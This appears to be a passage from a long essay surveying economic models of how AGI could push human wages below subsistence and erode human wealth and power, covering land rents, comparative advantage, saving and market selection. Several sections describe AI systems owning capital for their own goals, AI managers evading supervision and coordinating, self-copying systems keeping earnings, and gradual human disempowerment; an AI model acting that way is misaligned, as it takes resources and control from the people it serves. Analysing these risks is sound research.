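
Essential human work protects people in a different way, because machines must pay for it. Suppose every machine needs a yearly inspection that only a person can do, and one person can inspect 100 machines a year. A thousand machines then need ten inspectors and must pay them at least enough to live on. This protection requires work that machines depend on, not services that people sell only to each other, as in Moravec's service economy.

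If there are only ten inspection jobs and a hundred people apply, they bid the wage down to subsistence and ninety find no work, so the condition prevents extinction without preserving anything like the present population. It also lasts only as long as machines can't do the job. Farmers depended on horses for centuries until tractors replaced them. Paying inspectors more would give machine owners more reason to automate inspection or to design machines that need less of it. In his 2025 lecture, Korinek makes the general point that if a product takes 100 steps and machines can do only 99, the last step limits production, but in practice producers can often find a way around part of the obstacle.

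### Machines as their own customers

Moravec's robot companies depend on human customers, but Korinek considers it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. In the last row of the table, 4 units of machines produce 4 units of goods. The machines receive 2 units as wages and 2 as rent and spend all 4 on upkeep, so all the goods are sold without any human buying them.

For example, a mine sells ore to a smelter, the smelter sells metal to a robot factory, and the factory sells robots to the mine. Each needs customers, but the customers only have to want the goods and be able to pay for them. In such an economy, a toy company would go bankrupt and a drill-bit company would expand.

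The example shows that a machine-only economy could function. Whether one arises depends again on who owns the land. In the example, if people own it, they buy two thirds of all output and the machines buy the rest as upkeep. If machines own it, people buy nothing and output is twice as high. Losing human customers might bankrupt particular companies, but it would not stop the overall economy from growing.

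Korinek and Lockwood analyse a case in which people could live off such an economy. An AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. This spending does nothing for people and cannot be taxed, so their only income is a tax on the remaining output. A higher rate gives them more now but leaves less capital to grow, which reduces what they can tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a tree. Under their simplest assumptions, the best rate depends only on how impatient people are, and is about 4 per cent a year at the usual estimates of impatience. If people are less willing to put off consumption for the sake of growth, the best rate is about 11 per cent in their example.

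In their figures for that example, the AI's capital would grow by 20 per cent a year if it were untaxed. With a 4 per cent tax it still grows by about 15 per cent, and people's consumption grows at the same rate although they own no capital. But the model contains no land and no subsistence level, so it leaves out the possibility that people go hungry because the price of wheat land rises faster than the tax revenue. It also assumes a government that can make the AI pay the tax.

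### If machines can't replace every worker

The sum AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ in the production function means that human and machine work are perfect substitutes, so a machine that does four times as much as a person can always replace four people, and vice versa. Without the fixed resource, this assumption doesn't harm people. If *a* is 0, output is AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ, and a person produces Aₕ however many machines there are. Korinek (2018) reports the same finding, from work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*. Machines that fully replace workers don't necessarily hurt them when nothing is fixed, although labour's share of income goes to zero. If land is fixed, its owners eventually receive the whole gain and workers lose.

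Substitution does matter when the model includes land. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) drop the assumption and divide human work into tasks of different complexity, which machines learn to do starting with the simplest. Wages then depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining work more valuable. If there are enough extremely complex tasks, with no upper limit to their complexity, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever.

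In his 2025 lecture, Korinek showed a simulation from this research in which wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, and then collapse. He stresses that the 80 per cent comes from one particular choice of parameters. Wages rise at first because people are scarce in the jobs that only they can do, whereas in the earlier model's worked example the human wage falls as soon as people begin to build machines. Rising wages would therefore not show that people are safe from the outcome Korinek described in 2018. The earlier model's production function is reasonable for a time when machines can do every job, but poor for a period when they can do only some. Korinek thinks wages will very probably fall once machines can do every job.

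### If people don't multiply with their income

The other doubtful assumption is that people have more children whenever they can afford to feed them. At the human maximum, the entire gain from machines goes into a larger population living at bare subsistence. But most rich countries today have too few births to replace their populations. Korinek says in the same lecture that living standards in advanced countries rose about twentyfold after the Industrial Revolution because population grew more slowly than capital and technology.

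His 2019 talk offers alternatives. Population may grow at a fixed rate regardless of income, or people may spend extra income on education and health, which makes each of them more productive. He marks the Malthusian version as relevant to less developed countries, and even there it is less extreme than the rule in the main model:

N′ = min(1, x/s)(1 + n)N

Here N is this year's population, N′ is next year's, n is the normal growth rate, x is income per person and s is subsistence. Income above subsistence doesn't affect growth, but income below it reduces the population in proportion to the shortfall.

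Low birth rates change the favourable outcome a good deal, because the gains raise each person's income instead of the number of people. Suppose that the population stays at 1 and people own everything, with machines four times as productive as a person. Each person then receives 5/4 of subsistence, whereas a growing population would reach 4/3 with everyone at subsistence. When machines are 100 times as productive, each person in the fixed population receives about 25 times subsistence.

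For people who have lost their land, a wage of one eighth of subsistence would not buy enough food to live on, however many children they wanted. By Korinek's rule, the population would drop to about an eighth of its size in a single period.

It would help somewhat if the machines also chose not to multiply, but they would have to keep their numbers far below what the land could support. In the example, the land supports 4 units of machines. If machines owned all of it and kept their numbers to 1/16 of a unit, a sixty-fourth of what it could support, the first person to look for work there would earn exactly subsistence, and the second would earn slightly less.

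## Trade between a machine settlement and a human one

In the simplest version of Korinek's model, people and machines make the same good, so they have no reason to specialise, but real settlements make many goods. Economists since David Ricardo in 1817 have argued that two trading partners can both gain even when one is better at making everything, and some think this will keep people in work however capable machines become. If they are right, machines could outgrow people without pricing them out of food.

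### Four units of computing instead of one

Suppose a machine can make 20 units of computing in a day or do 10 repairs, while a person can make 1 unit of computing or do 2 repairs. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of computing for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a unit. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides can gain if she trades each one for between half a unit and 2 units of computing.

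The price within that range depends on how many machines there are. If anyone can copy machines freely, the machine settlement soon needs far more repairs than people can do, so some machines have to do repairs too. Their owners will allow this only if repairs earn as much as computing, which requires a price of 2 units of computing per repair. At that price the person sells her 2 repairs for 4 units of computing, whereas she could have made only 1 unit herself. This is the best price she could get, and the entire gain from the trade goes to her.

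The person may still be unable to afford food. A machine earns 20 units a day and, as in the earlier example of bidding for energy, machines multiply until their earnings only just cover their upkeep. Upkeep then costs about 20 units a day, so if she needs as many resources as a machine does, her 4 units buy a fifth of what she needs to survive.

Better machines make the person worse off. Suppose a new model can make 40 units of computing or do 20 repairs for the same upkeep. A repair still sells for 2 units of computing and the person still earns 4, but those 4 units now buy only a tenth of a machine's upkeep because computing has become cheaper relative to food and energy.

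Under Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two trading partners need not both specialise, as Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed*. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. A machine settlement that can copy its workers is large enough to do this, so it need not leave the repairs to people, whereas popular accounts, in which both sides specialise, would have people do them.

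### A settlement with its own land

The outcome is different if the people own fields that feed them. They might spend half the week farming and the other half on repairs. Each day of repairs earns them 4 units of computing, compared with the 1 they could make themselves, and their food does not depend on the price of energy. If the terms of trade became bad enough, they could stop trading and live as they did before the machines came. A tenant who buys her food has no such fallback, because the machines' bids determine her rent.

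Restrepo applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all valuable work, and imagines a small group of workers moving to a "no-AGI zone", where they produce exactly as people did before AGI and make as much per person. A competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as possible, so this move cannot increase total output. The workers must therefore have earned at least as much outside the zone as they make inside it, which means total wages after AGI cannot be lower than before it.

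The proof assumes that human skill and computing capacity are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo accepts that it fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone must then compete with the AGI economy for them. He adds that total income from labour, land and other scarce factors would still rise in this case, and that people own all of these factors. Like Korinek's model, this argument treats people as a single owner.

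In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". For Restrepo's result to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with none. Today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could still hurt workers. The owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work contributes.

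### How scarce will machines be?

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that comparative advantage can preserve human work even if AI becomes better than people at every task. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because his hours are limited and he can earn more by making deals. AI is limited by compute in the same way that the venture capitalist is limited by time, and human work doesn't use compute.

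In Smith's main example, a certain amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering work to gain a $1,000 appointment, so the human doctor keeps the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

This works because compute is expensive. At Smith's price, the full amount costs $2,000. If the work can be divided, the AI needs only a fifth of that compute, costing $400, to match the human doctor's appointment. But if chip factories produce so much compute that the full amount costs only $50, the AI can match her for $10, and no patient has to pay her more than that.

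In the repair example, too, the person earns at most a fifth of what a machine earns, whether machines are scarce or plentiful. If a shortage of chips limits the number of machines, a machine might earn ten times its upkeep. A person who earns a fifth of that earns twice a machine's upkeep, and could live quite well on it. If copying continues until a machine earns only its upkeep, she earns at most a fifth of that upkeep, which is too little to live well on.

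Smith answers the objection that compute will become cheap by arguing that abundant AI makes society richer and that richer people demand more AI, so the value of compute's best alternative use keeps rising without limit. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute instead settles at a constant level as the stock grows, and it falls toward that level if compute is the binding constraint. Output still rises without limit because the amount of compute keeps growing.

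Smith identifies energy as the weak point in his argument. People need energy but not compute, and if more energy were all it took to make more AI, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He doubts that energy is the main limit today. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years (Rock's Law) while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. This is good evidence about factories that people build and run, but weaker evidence about a settlement whose machines can build the factories themselves.

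Smith complains in a new introduction to his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone. He had claimed only that such jobs were possible if something limited AI but not people. He now wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. This brings him close to his opponents, since he expects comparative advantage to protect people only if there is a physical or legal limit on AI.

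Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He doesn't dispute the theory of comparative advantage. It shows that people gain by specialising and trading, which is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. Barnett's argument about wages uses the production function

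Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour including AI, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both increase a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by 1,000⁻ᶜ.

The result depends heavily on c, the exponent on land. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage, and technology has to double to make up for it. If c is 0.5, as in the worked example for Korinek's model, the wage falls to about a thirtieth of its original level, and technology has to improve about thirtyfold. Better technology could also make land less important, for example by raising crop yields, but the formula leaves this out because its exponents are fixed.

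Barnett expects technology to win this race at first, perhaps for many years after AGI arrives, but he thinks physical limits must eventually stop its progress. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages fall towards the cost of sustaining a machine, as they do in Korinek's model. He expects this cost to be less than a person needs for the same work, because even a machine no more energy-efficient than a brain would not get tired or distracted.

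Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance of starvation wages by 2045 has to rest on his short-run argument, because a limit that might be thousands of years away cannot support it. In the short-run argument, AI systems multiply much faster than the factories and railways they need to work with. The world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the US rail network would be a huge undertaking. Barnett acknowledges that AI could also speed up construction, and he presents both probabilities as guesses.

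People might live comfortably even if wages collapsed. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply as wages fall, because people also have income from investments.

Some of the optimists' evidence concerns a different situation, in which machines can do only part of a job. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiologists, who still talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment, even though algorithms can now read chest X-rays better than they can. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can also rise while automation is partial, and collapse later.

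### What the newer models predict

In Restrepo's model, people can earn a wage even after AGI can do everything. He divides work into bottlenecks, which have to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is his example of a bottleneck, and arts and crafts may be supplementary. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Their wage for either kind of work cannot exceed the cost of the compute that would do the same work, because at a higher wage it would be worth automating their work.

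The ceiling stays in place as the economy grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. All the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. That total might one day reach 10⁵⁴, and eight billion people would then contribute less than one part in 10²⁵ of it. Labour's share of income goes to zero, but wages stay positive.

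Whether that wage buys enough food is a separate question. Restrepo lists feeding and sheltering people among the bottlenecks that compute can take over and expand without limit. If land is fixed, this would require AI to keep finding ways to grow more food on it. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, but his model does not show that it would do so quickly enough.

Korinek and Suh show how much a fixed factor, such as minerals, can affect wages. In one of their simulations without such a factor, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they start to recover after about nine years, once the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce again. A fixed factor limits how much capital is worth accumulating. As long as the automated share of tasks keeps approaching 100 per cent, automation then overtakes capital within a finite time, however long some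 tasks resist automation. When minerals receive a tenth of all income, wages in the simulation peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than the capital that could replace her.

In two papers, people have better prospects, at least for a time. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) derives the share of income going to labour at which wages are highest, and finds that this share depends only on capital per worker. By its estimate, labour's current share is above that level, so further automation would reduce the share but raise the average wage, though some workers could still lose. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income does not have to vanish as the range of tasks that need people shrinks towards nothing, provided that technology makes the remaining human work more productive fast enough or that capital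 grows fast enough.

The third paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), describes an economy with six coders who are bad at writing and six writers who are bad at coding. A firm's weaker skill limits its output. Coders earn 1.49 units each when they work only with each other and 4.13 when they team up with writers, although nobody's skills have improved. Such a mixed team can outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person.

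People's advantage in this model disappears if AI systems become good enough at working together. Human firms stop growing when coordinating more people costs more than those people add. If AI agents can share information so well that output per agent keeps rising with the size of the firm, a giant AI firm can outcompete human firms quite suddenly. Imas and colleagues also agree with Restrepo that an AI anyone can copy for the cost of compute doesn't earn the premium that human experts earn for being scarce.

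Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* suggests a much milder outcome over the next few years than Barnett fears, with painful losses for some workers but wages still far above subsistence. Even in its extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have.

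### Horses and tractors

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but as Smith acknowledges, this did not stop their numbers from falling. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

The decline was slow at first. There were still about 19 million in 1930, although farmers had been able to buy petrol tractors since before the First World War. Early tractors could plough, but they were too clumsy to weed between rows of maize or cotton, so farmers who bought one usually kept some horses. Horses in 1920 were in much the same position as radiologists today, in that machines could do part of their work but not all of it. General-purpose tractors such as the Farmall, which came out in 1924, could both plough and weed. American farmers had about a quarter of a million tractors in 1920 and more than four million in 1960.

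Around 1915, about 90 million acres in the United States, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, grew feed for horses and mules. Tractors run on fuel instead, and by 1960 farmers had turned nearly all of this land over to other uses, mainly growing food for people and for livestock they could sell. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, one population shrinks because another uses up the resources it needs, but horses lost this land because the farmers who owned it no longer needed them and could make more money from other crops. An efficient machine can therefore displace a population without consuming any of its food.

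Horses in towns met a similar fate. Smith notes that their feed became cheaper, but stables took up expensive urban land and horses needed a lot of human attention. When cars and lorries arrived, people had better uses for the land and their time.

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to these horses in the early 1980s. He expected people's role in production to diminish as the role of horses had before machines eliminated it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* applies the comparison to jobs that people might keep because others prefer a human, such as sport and companionship. People still keep horses for entertainment, but there are far fewer horses than before the car, and no economic law guarantees as many such jobs as there are people who want them.

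The usual reply is that horses, unlike people, owned nothing and could not vote or retrain. Retraining did help people at the time. The US farm population roughly halved between 1915 and 1960, partly because of the tractors that replaced horses, and millions of people moved to jobs in factories and offices. But they could do this because machines could not do those jobs. If AI can learn any new job as quickly as a person can, retraining will not protect people from being replaced.

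Property makes a more lasting difference. The farmers who owned the 90 million acres could sell other crops when they stopped growing oats, and landowners in Korinek's economy likewise live on rent as their wages fall. Workers without property are closer to the position of the horses, although they can vote and nobody owns them.

Smith expects voters to make governments tax the owners of AI or restrict its use of energy long before people starve. But he also gives two examples of markets sending local resources to richer people far away. Agribusiness takes most of the water of the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves households in the area short. In India in the late 1800s, cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. The Indians who starved had no vote in the colonial government, so the famine fits Smith's view that voters would not allow mass starvation, but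 it also suggests what could happen to people whose votes no longer count.

### What an acre earns

Energy and computing companies already compete with American farmers for land. Cropland rented for an average of about $160 an acre in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture, while solar developers often offer landowners $1,000 or more. The landowner may earn six times as much as before, but a tenant growing maize cannot match that rent and has to find another field, as Moravec's wheat farmer did when the robot companies arrived.

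Data-centre developers usually buy their land. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, they have paid more than $1 million an acre, while the average acre of US cropland is worth a little under $6,000. Most of that difference reflects access to power and fibre-optic cables, so a remote wheat field would sell for far less.

These bids have had little effect on the food supply because the developers need little land. In 2020, solar and wind farms together took up about 424,000 acres of rural America, equal to less than 0.05 per cent of the country's farmland. Solar power has expanded a great deal since then, but the horses of 1915 needed about two hundred times the 2020 area. Much of the electricity also goes to homes and ordinary businesses rather than to AI. A legal limit of the kind Smith wants would keep little farmland from developers today. It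 would start to matter if they wanted tens of millions of acres, and by then they would have far more money to spend on opposing it.

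## Ownership and saving: whom markets select

Most versions of the scenario assume that markets pass resources to whoever uses them most efficiently. Economists have debated this since the mid-twentieth century. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that profitable firms survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists could safely assume that surviving firms maximise profits, because a firm that fails to do so loses resources and needs outside money to keep going.

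*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces what became of this idea. In Alchian's own version, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, since someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A human settlement could therefore waste half its energy for centuries and still do well, until a less wasteful neighbour arrived.

Maximising profits can also put a firm out of business. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises its expected dividends pays out cash it would need to survive a run of losses, so it eventually goes bankrupt. Firms that keep more cash have a chance of lasting forever. In a model that Blume and Easley published in 2002, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones because firms expand using their own earnings, and this expansion changes prices and therefore which firms are profitable.

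### Bread, ice and concrete

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied real factories in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). Economists usually measure a plant's productivity by its revenue, which mixes up how much the plant makes with how much it charges. The three used five US manufacturing censuses between 1977 and 1997 and picked 11 products that are much the same whoever makes them, including white bread, block ice, ready-mixed concrete and cardboard boxes. The census recorded quantities as well as sales for these products, so they could separate physical output per unit of input from price in some 17,000 observations.

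Suppose one concrete plant makes 120 truckloads from the same inputs that another uses to make 100. If the more efficient plant is in the country and gets $80 a load, while the other is next to a building boom and gets $100, the efficient plant takes in $9,600 and the other $10,000. The data contained many such cases, and physically productive plants tended to charge less, with a correlation of about −0.5. Physical productivity helped plants survive to the next census, but strong demand for their output helped more.

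So markets select for profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency. A settlement of people with a good harbour or loyal customers might outlast more efficient machines for a while. But the study compared plants that people ran under the same laws, and none of them faced a rival a hundred times as productive, a gap that would probably outweigh a good location.

### Patience and accuracy

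Firms belong to investors, and a badly run firm can last as long as somebody keeps putting money into it. Whether markets weed out bad firms therefore depends partly on whether they weed out bad investors.

Blume and Easley's 1992 theorem concerns investors who follow fixed rules for saving and betting. An investor who saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else, and spreads the savings according to the true probabilities of events, eventually owns everything. But Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that when everyone saves at the same rate and nobody follows the winning rule, the most accurate forecaster doesn't necessarily get richest.

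Sandroni closed much of the gap by assuming complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays out only if the 2060 harvest fails. If traders are equally patient, the survivors in his model are those with correct expectations. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to any economy in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Survival in such an economy depends only on patience and beliefs.

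In the simplest case, where the odds are the same every year, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The discount factor β measures patience. A trader with a β of 0.96 values a benefit next year at 96 per cent of the same benefit now. The sum measures forecasting error, where p(s) is the true probability of event s and q(s) is the probability the trader gives it. The error is zero if the trader has every probability right. Any trader whose index is lower than another's vanishes in the long run, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero.

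Suppose harvests are good in half of all years, but one trader believes they are good in 70 per cent. Her forecasting error is 0.087. She bets against an equally patient trader who knows the true odds and starts with the same wealth. After 50 years, 25 of them with good harvests, she has about 1 per cent as much wealth as he does.

Greater patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. An AI-led investor with a discount factor (β) of 0.99 has an advantage of 0.031 over a person with a β of 0.96. That would be enough to offset the error of believing that harvests are good 62 per cent of the time, but not 70 per cent.

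The index doesn't include output per unit of upkeep or attitudes to risk. Intelligence matters only if it improves forecasts, so a more intelligent agent loses to a less intelligent one that saves more and forecasts equally well. Having the highest index is necessary for survival but, as Blume and Easley later showed, not sufficient.

The theorems also depend on strong assumptions, including complete markets. When markets are incomplete, investors with wrong beliefs can end up with the wealth. If some investors are far too optimistic about an asset, they push its price so high that sensible investors see little point in saving and spend instead, while the optimists save more. A machine population that overestimated the returns on new factories could outgrow people in this way because of its mistake. The markets people would most need are also missing, since nobody can sell reliable insurance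 against the end of property rights.

The traders in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) live forever. This makes a trader's dwindling share of consumption seem less objectionable than a family's would, because an impatient trader who sells his future consumption enjoys the proceeds himself. If a great-grandmother does the same, her descendants are poorer because of a sale they never agreed to.

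Total resources in that model also have an upper limit, so traders who vanish end up with almost nothing to consume, rather than merely owning a small share. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that markets still select against bad forecasters in economies without such a limit, as long as traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result can't be generalised much further.

### A century of saving

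Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and AI-led owners own the other 10 per cent. Both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth. At the end of each year, people spend 4 per cent of what they have and AI-led owners spend 1 per cent. Human wealth is multiplied each year by 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056, and AI-led wealth by 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089.

| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share of all wealth |
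|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 71 | about 48 | 50% |
| 100 | about 230 | 29% |
| 200 | about 54,000 | 2% |

The 10 per cent return does not affect the shares, because both sides earn it. Only the ratio of 0.99 to 0.96 matters, and its logarithm is 0.031, the same as the difference in patience above. An investor whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, and who has a β of 0.96, chooses to spend exactly 4 per cent of their wealth a year.

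If factories can make more food and housing as people demand more, nobody needs to worry about the last column. People are 230 times as rich after a century, so they can buy far more of everything they used to buy, although they have lost influence over what the economy produces.

Now suppose that food depends on a fixed area of land that the AI-led owners also want, and that the price of this land rises in line with total wealth, which has grown about 714-fold. A 230-fold increase in human wealth then buys only a third as much land as before. A family that could originally afford three times the food it needs can now afford slightly less than it needs. If the family owns the land that feeds it and refuses to sell, the higher price does not harm it, as Korinek's land-owning result implies.

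In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. Even if the share stays at 5 per cent, the average rent on a fixed supply of resources rises 714-fold when the economy grows 714-fold. Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, though they think this may be a long way off.

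The assumption that AI-led owners save more also needs a reason, and one is that their upkeep may cost less. Suppose a person and a machine each own $200,000, which earns $20,000 a year. If the person needs $16,000 to live and the machine needs $2,000, the person's wealth can grow by at most 2 per cent a year and the machine's by 9. With $20 million each, both could save almost all of their 10 per cent return. Lower upkeep therefore affects who can save, but mainly among the poor.

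Selection also favours AI-led owners that save. Even if AI-led owners on average spent as large a share of their wealth as people do, those that spent least would own a growing part of the machines' wealth, and the average would move towards their spending rate. A settlement on an interstellar frontier might save everything for expansion. But selection also works among people, and a human trust that spends only 1 per cent a year keeps up with the machines.

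### Living off the machines

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that wealth shares would stay fixed. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. If people also spent no faster than anyone else, they would keep their 90 per cent share.

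Trammell and Patel don't expect such stability even among people. In the past, inequality from saving corrected itself, because extra tools were of little use without extra workers. As the rich accumulated tools, the return on them fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the tools, this correction stops, and the share of income going to owners of capital rises towards 100 per cent.

Most of the world would then end up with those who start richest, save the most, commit their heirs to saving and invest by something like the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, an investment might have an even chance each year of tripling or losing everything. Its average return is 50 per cent a year, but anyone who puts in all their money every year is soon bankrupt. Someone who puts in half each year typically ends up no richer. Under the Kelly rule, an investor puts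 in a quarter, which gives typical growth of about 6 per cent a year.

"People own the machines" is also a statement about an average. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 per cent of households in the United States hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might one day be worth covering with solar panels.

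They therefore want a steep tax on capital, and it has to be worldwide because investors can otherwise invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the investor will have twice as much in the lower-tax country after eight to nine years. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year at most. Moravec's tribes would face the same difficulty with their robot companies.

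They also suggest a minimum rate of spending, like the 5 per cent that American law requires of charitable foundations. In the example with a 90 per cent share, requiring everyone to spend 4 per cent a year would keep the shares where they began. The rule would also slow the growth of the whole economy, and would fail if AI-led owners could pass off new factories as consumption.

### Leaks

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people would keep their share even if they started out owning everything. He cites the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled most governments at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments at the time, yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had little influence.

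One reason was that the valuable capital shifted from farmland to factories. Landlords could in principle have bought a stake in every new factory, but much of the growth came from small firms that expanded out of their own profits and never sought landlords' money. Landlords also knew what a tenant could earn from a field and could charge nearly all of it as rent, but they had no idea what a cotton mill would earn there, so the mill owner kept whatever it earned above the rent.

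Millidge argues that any such leak compounds. If 1 per cent of the new value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves in about 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents probably capture less than 50 per cent of the new value in each round, which would leave them with less than 1 per cent after seven rounds. The leak can shrink people's share as much as the difference in saving does. Even if AI-led owners spent 4 per cent a year like everyone else, people's share would fall from 90 to 33 per cent in a century if 1 per cent of human wealth passed to those owners each year through fees, bad bargains and clever contracts.

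The mill owners who displaced the landlords were people with a legal right to own mills. Trammell and Patel expect such turnover to stop under full automation, because the entrepreneurs will themselves be capital that people own and can leave to their children. If an AI system founds a company and the law assigns all of it to the system's owner, newcomers get nothing. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI systems will be able to keep what they earn.

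A legal ban on machine property would help people here, but it would not stop the "agency rents" that Korinek warned of. Millidge expects AI managers to be harder to supervise than human ones, because they would be faster and better informed and might coordinate with each other. Someone who owns tiny stakes in thousands of companies also has little reason to watch any one of them. People could therefore lose control of companies they still legally own.

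Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than today for decades or centuries while their share fell, and that their political power on Earth would outlast their economic power. Their long-run survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed and how far those systems wanted the same resources as people. He also sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that are independent of any owner. But a few built by mistake or out of malice might be enough, if they could copy themselves and keep their earnings.

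### If states no longer need people

A share register protects its owners only if somebody enforces it. According to *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a property right is in practice often a row in a database that a state or company runs. The row has value because the state has the force, the information and the will to act on it. The essay lists Trammell's work among the economic writing that assumes stable property without asking who would govern. It also warns about stacking such assumptions, since ten that each have a 60 per cent chance of holding would all hold only 0.6 per cent of the time. That figure treats the assumptions as independent, which they wouldn't be, because a state that kept its courts honest would probably keep its elections honest too.

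*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why the will to enforce might fade. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices, which gave them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order or let a revolt succeed. If AI systems fund, guard and staff the state, these reasons all weaken at about the same time. Competition with other states pushes governments to automate anyway.

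Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A pension or a tax on capital would make people depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depends on them for revenue, so it may be a weaker defence against absolute disempowerment than it appears.

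Their main existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, so it has few taxpayers and can ignore them. Moravec's Gulf monarchies are rentier states that allow their citizens little say but have still paid them generously for decades. Foreign workers do much of the labour there and have far fewer rights, so being useful is not enough to win protection. However, these governments still rely on citizens as officials and soldiers, and no state has yet tried to do without people altogether.

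According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI dominates everything while property law stays the same. This objection is strongest for AI systems that nobody controls. AI systems that obey the law could do all the work and still respect a human's title to a field, just as soldiers today could seize farms but usually don't.

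Trammell and Patel consider the political risk, but think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because society would no longer need to let people keep large fortunes as a reward for hard work. They also suggest that people who aren't needed for production may keep some power, because the ability to destroy things could remain widespread. For example, an unemployed worker might still be able to threaten the rich with an engineered virus. They don't recommend such threats, and hope people will have a milder source of leverage that is enough to demand a say in the laws.

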